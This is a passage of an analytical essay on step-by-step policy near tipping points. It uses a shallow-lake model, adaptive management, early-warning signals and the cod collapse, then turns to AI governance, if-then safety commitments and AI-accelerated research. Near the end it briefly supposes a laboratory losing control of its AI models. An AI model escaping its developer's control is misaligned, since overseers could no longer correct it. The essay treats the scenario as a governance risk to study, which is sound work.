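| **EU AI Act** | Too early to judge | Failed when general-purpose models spread | Partly failed for lack of standards and staff |
| **Twin-engined airliners** | Held | Mostly held | Held |

The table supports Dror, since small steps worked best where his conditions came closest to holding. But it is easy to fill in with hindsight. A banking official who applied his first condition in 2004 would have seen profitable banks and few failures, and concluded that small steps were enough. There were more signs that the other two conditions were failing. Capital requirements depend on a bank's risk-weighted assets. In the large banks that Acharya and colleagues studied, total assets rose from 1.8 to 2.2 times risk-weighted assets between 2000 and 2006. For a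 bank whose official capital ratio stayed at 8 per cent, that rise would have reduced capital from 4.4 to 3.6 per cent of total assets.

Four of these five cases are also well known because something went wrong or came late. Suppose that 100 new products appear under gradual rules, the rules keep up with 90 of them, and the other ten cause crises. A writer who studies only the crises will find gradual rules behind every one and may conclude that such rules always fail, although they worked nine times in ten. Nobody has the complete list of financial and digital innovations needed to calculate the real failure rate.

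Comparisons between countries that faced the same innovation avoid part of this difficulty. Spain and Portugal applied their ordinary capital rule to conduits, and Japan extended familiar licensing rules to crypto exchanges. Both approaches were modest extensions of existing policy, and they worked better than the alternatives because officials had applied them before the crisis.

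## Can step-by-step learning work near a tipping point?

After each financial failure, governments could still rewrite the rules, and most banking systems recovered. But some systems do not return to their earlier condition when officials correct a mistake. A regime shift is a large, lasting change in how a system behaves once it passes a threshold, or tipping point. Ecologists have studied these shifts closely and also developed adaptive management, the most careful form of step-by-step learning.

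### Policy as a planned experiment

Adaptive management means running policy as a planned series of experiments. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues introduced it in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and Carl Walters developed the mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). Managers write down their goals and several rival explanations of how the system works. They choose an action that should produce different results depending on which explanation is right. Then they monitor the results, drop or revise the explanations whose predictions were poor, and choose the next action.

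The Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, for example, traps sand that used to form beaches in the Grand Canyon. In 1996 its operators released a week-long artificial flood to see whether high water would rebuild the beaches. It did, but researchers found that much of the sand had come from the lower parts of existing sandbars, when they had expected it to come from the riverbed. Operators timed later floods to follow storms that wash new sand into the river.

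An official who was muddling through would have adjusted the dam's flow slightly and kept whatever seemed to work better. Lindblom's officials choose each step to improve results, whereas adaptive managers also choose it for what they can learn, which may require a larger step. Suppose fish numbers naturally vary by about 20 per cent from year to year. If a policy raised them by 20 per cent, the effect would be clear with about eight years of data before the change and eight after. A 2 per cent rise would take centuries to detect.

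The ecologist Stephen Carpenter advised trying alternatives "that seem sensible and safe" (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2015), but a step that seems safe near a tipping point can be unsafe.

### A lake that looks healthy

Fertiliser from farms carries phosphorus into lakes, where it feeds algae. In a shallow lake, plants on the bottom help to keep the water clear. If the algae become thick enough to block the light, the plants die, and phosphorus recycled within the lake feeds still more algae. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, describe this with one equation:

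dx/dt = a − 0.6x + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the phosphorus in the water and a is the inflow. The lake loses phosphorus at the rate 0.6x. The last term is recycling, which is negligible when x is small and then rises steeply. The lake settles where the right-hand side is zero. With an inflow of 0.10, this happens at x = 0.33, because 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0, and at x = 1, because 0.10 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0. The same inflow can therefore sustain either a clear lake or a murky one.

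Suppose officials let farmers increase the inflow by 0.01 at a time and wait for the lake to settle after each step.

| Inflow | Phosphorus once the lake settles | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **0.08** | 0.19 | |
| **0.09** | 0.24 | +0.05 |
| **0.10** | 0.33 | +0.09 |
| **0.11** | 1.08 | +0.75 |
| **Back to 0.10** | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| **Back to 0.09** | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| **Back to 0.08** | 0.19 | −0.63 |

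After two increases with mild effects, the officials would reasonably expect a third to be mild. Even an official who noticed that the effect had nearly doubled, and expected it to do so again, would predict a level of only about 0.50. The record of earlier steps was accurate, but all of them were below the threshold of 0.1021.

The officials also watched the phosphorus level when they should have watched how far it was from the boundary between the clear and murky states. After a disturbance such as a storm, a lake clears again if its phosphorus is below the boundary and turns murky if it is above. The second increase in inflow, from 0.09 to 0.10, lowered the boundary from 0.75 to 0.50. Phosphorus rose by only 0.09, but the shock needed to flip the lake fell from 0.51 to 0.17.

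Lindblom's remedy of withdrawing the last step fails here once the lake has settled. The inflow has to fall to just under 0.09 before the water clears. If the lake lost phosphorus at a rate of 0.5x or less, instead of 0.6x, even stopping the inflow would not restore it.

A quick correction can still work. After the inflow rises to 0.11, phosphorus takes about 19 units of the model's time to climb from 0.33 to 0.50. Officials can save the lake by returning the inflow to 0.10 within that time. After that, they need a larger cut, to 0.09, which works for about another 17 units. But the small correction stops working just as phosphorus reaches 0.50, the level the careful official had predicted.

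Knowing the threshold does not remove the danger, because people have reasons to go close to it. Mäler and colleagues calculated the best inflow for a community that values both farming and clear water. With the weights they gave to each, it was 0.10, 2 per cent below the threshold. If two communities shared the lake and each looked after its own interests, the inflow would settle either at 0.1012, even closer to the threshold, or at a much higher level that would leave the lake murky and both communities worse off.

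### Finding the threshold without crossing it

In *Can We Predict Thresholds Without Crossing Them?* (2003), a chapter of his book on regime shifts, Carpenter simulated several strategies for managing a lake with an unknown threshold, running each 1,000 times. Under trial and error, managers made small adjustments to the inflow according to the latest phosphorus level, much as Lindblom would have advised. The lake turned murky in roughly 70 per cent of those runs, and planned experiments were about as risky.

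The safest managers set a fixed inflow and reduced it whenever the previous year's inflow or the estimated recycling was too high. Their lakes turned murky in about 5 per cent of runs. When Carpenter combined safety rules with experiments, the risk was lower than with experiments alone but higher than with a fixed inflow and no safety rule.

Managers' estimates of the threshold improved markedly only in runs where the lake crossed it, even though Carpenter made learning easier than it would be in reality, for instance by giving the managers the correct equations. However, he started every lake near its threshold, so the 70 per cent figure does not estimate the danger to an ordinary lake.

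Cautious managers therefore keep the lake clear but gather little evidence that their caution is necessary, and farmers who want a higher limit can point to years of clear water. Managers with many similar lakes can experiment on a few and apply the results to the rest. But Carpenter (2003), in *Outline of Excellence in Ecology volume*, was pessimistic about learning from safe experiments in a system that is the only one of its kind.

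### Warnings before a shift

Managers might not need to know the threshold if they could tell that it was near. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues explained why this is sometimes possible. As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. In the lake model, a small disturbance halves in about 3 units of time at an inflow of 0.08, 4 at 0.09 and 12 at 0.10. Each day's measurement therefore resembles the previous day's more closely, and the fluctuations grow as disturbances accumulate.

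Carpenter, Cole and colleagues looked for these signals in a real lake (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). They added 42 largemouth bass to the 39 adults already there and kept a neighbouring lake unchanged for comparison. Bass eat small fish, which eat tiny animals that graze on algae, so adding bass gradually reorganised the whole food web. Sensors measured the algae's chlorophyll every five minutes. The warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

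The experiment confirmed the theory under what Carpenter and colleagues called ideal conditions, with slow change, frequent measurements and a second lake for comparison. It did not test whether the shift could be stopped, but a later experiment did. Researchers led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia fertilised a lake until its readings crossed limits they had set beforehand, then stopped. The algae soon declined, while a lake they kept fertilising had a large bloom. The warning had come more than two weeks before the bloom.

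Two weeks was enough because the researchers controlled the fertiliser themselves. Most managers have to deal with phosphorus from many farms, much of it already in the soil. Contamin and Ellison (2009) found in a lake model that even managers capable of rapid, intensive action needed at least 20 years' warning.

Signals have been much less reliable in ordinary monitoring data. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined long records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes. Only four of the 18 records contained what they classified as a critical transition, the kind of shift the theory describes. Most indicators predicted change no better than chance.

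False alarms and missed shifts also occur in theory. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always produce the signals although they have no tipping point. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, explain that a sudden shock can push a system over the boundary without slowing down beforehand. Conditions that change faster than the system can adjust can do the same. A lack of warning signals is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially when change is fast.

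### The collapse of the Newfoundland cod

Canada managed the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador by trial and error. Fishing boats took a record catch of about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock then shrank. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast and set quotas low enough for the stock to recover. By 1988 the quota was 266,000 tonnes.

Scientists estimated the stock partly from how much trawlers caught per hour. Those catches stayed high because skippers could find where the remaining fish gathered. In 1989 the scientists concluded that they had greatly overestimated the stock. Meeting the government's own conservation target would have required a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous one. The government set it at 235,000, then lowered it to about 199,000 in 1990 and 190,000 in 1991.

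In July 1992 Canada closed its northern cod fishery after the spawning stock had fallen to about 1 per cent of its former size. The closure put about 30,000 people out of work. Ministers expected it to last two years, but it lasted 32. When commercial fishing resumed in 2024, the quota was 18,000 tonnes, or 7 per cent of the 1988 quota.

Every cut was in the right direction, and the largest was about 15 per cent. The cuts totalled 29 per cent over three years, whereas the scientists' advice implied an immediate cut of 53 per cent. But the case is not a clean test of tipping points, because biologists still disagree about how much cold water and a shortage of prey contributed, and a slow recovery does not prove that the stock had crossed a threshold. The case also doesn't show a failure of adaptive management, because nobody designed the quotas to find out which estimate of the stock was right.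 Managers could have tested the estimates by reducing fishing sharply in one area and comparing it with the others.

### Which remedies are still incremental

Officials can take small steps and still keep a safety margin if they stop early. In the lake model, the best place to stop is just below an inflow of 0.09, where the murky state cannot last and the lake recovers from any single storm. Farmers would give up about a tenth of the inflow they could have at 0.10. But the mild results of the officials' own steps will not give them a reason to stop. They have to get that reason from other lakes or from a theory of how the lake works, and Lindblom hoped to manage without much theory.

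Officials can also set limits in advance, deciding which measurement will trigger action and what they will do. If Canada had tied the cod quota to the scientists' estimate by a fixed rule, the quota would have halved in 1989. This remedy stops being incremental when the limit is reached, because the response may have to be drastic. In one of Carpenter's strategies, for example, managers cut the inflow to a quarter of its normal level.

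Reversible trials and faster monitoring are still fully incremental. A trial on one lake among many limits the damage, and frequent measurements give officials more of those 19 units of time to correct a mistake. Neither helps much if the system is unique and its managers cannot act quickly.

### Carrying the argument over to AI

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They want regulators to act early, keep revising their rules, and accept less evidence before intervening. For example, a regulator might tighten safety standards when interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results. They argue that harm spreading through connected systems multiplies during a delay, while the costs of early precautions often only add up. The claim about costs is plausible for an extra round of testing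 but less so for broad restrictions, as Winter and Bullock's example of nuclear power suggests.

Kolt and colleagues also see advantages in open-ended rules that let regulators decide what evidence should trigger action, since nobody can anticipate every case. Canadian ministers had that freedom with the cod fishery and used it to delay, which is a reason to be wary of such rules. Xavier wants institutions to agree on triggers beforehand, and these would leave less room for delay because they would take effect automatically. He would also classify each public use of AI partly by how easily officials could reverse an error, which is a good guide to where they can safely learn by trial and error.

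Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, proposes treating every AI regulation as an experiment to monitor and revise, but warns that incremental adjustment cannot undo some developments, so he recommends testing policies in simulations first. Simulations can expose a fragile policy, as Carpenter's did. But Carpenter had reasonable equations for a lake, and nobody has comparable ones for AI and the society using it.

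### If-then commitments

AI developers have adopted a version of limits set in advance. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic published the first major policy of this kind in September 2023, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks.

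In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, but it applied them because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In the cod fishery, by contrast, ministers treated uncertainty as a reason for smaller cuts.

A trigger has to come well before the danger, because tests are occasional and safeguards take time to build. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months. If the company tests every three months and needs five months to prepare, eight months could pass before the safeguards are ready, and the length could grow fourfold in that time. The trigger should therefore be at 10 hours.

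A company that makes such a promise can usually change it. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to stop training if it could not provide adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued. This may be true, but the shared lake presents the same problem, since each community has a reason to go closer to the threshold than both would choose together. A legal limit on every developer would reduce that pressure.

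### Does AI have tipping points?

People choose the threshold in an if-then commitment, whereas a tipping point is a property of the system, so an AI model could cross the threshold without anything like a tipping point occurring. Kolt and colleagues compare the sudden appearance of new abilities to water freezing. One of their examples is OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25 per cent of the FrontierMath problems when earlier models had solved 2 per cent. But smooth progress also looks like a jump when it is measured at only two points, and many other apparent jumps turned out to be gradual once tests gave partial credit.

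O’Brien and colleagues list five criteria for a critical transition, which can serve as a test for AI too.

| Criterion | What would show it in AI | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt change** | A broad measure of ability leaves its trend suddenly | Faster growth, but no clear break |
| **Self-reinforcing feedback** | Better models speed up the work on their successors | Probably present at Anthropic |
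| **Gradual cause** | The change follows a steady rise in computing or research effort | Computing has grown steadily, but there is no clear break to explain |
| **Two stable states** | Similar laboratories settle into very different rates of progress | None |
| **Difficult return** | Removing the cause does not restore the earlier state | Untested for research, but true of open-weight releases |

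This evidence does not show that AI has a tipping point like the lake's, but small steps can be dangerous without one. For example, an open-weight release is irreversible even if the model is only slightly better than the last. A model that improves abruptly may do little harm if its developer has the only copy and can withdraw it. Trial and error is most dangerous when a change is both abrupt and irreversible.

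The most likely candidate for a true tipping point is AI that speeds up AI research. In a simple model, each advance leads to another that is r times as large. All the advances together add up to twice the first one if r is 0.5, five times if r is 0.8, and ten times if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the total grows without limit. A laboratory whose r rose slowly from 0.5 to 0.9 would see research speed up, much as the lake officials saw phosphorus rise, and could mistake this for ordinary progress. It could still lower r by giving AI less of the work, unless it had lost control of its models or its competitors had learned the same methods.

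Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research offers a safe way to study this. The company could compare the pace of research just before and just after its staff start using each model. One comparison would be weak evidence, because two weeks is short and people need time to learn a new tool. Comparisons across several models could show whether the boost is growing. If the simple model is roughly right, the threshold is always at 1, so Anthropic would also have an advantage over the lake managers, who did not know where theirs was.
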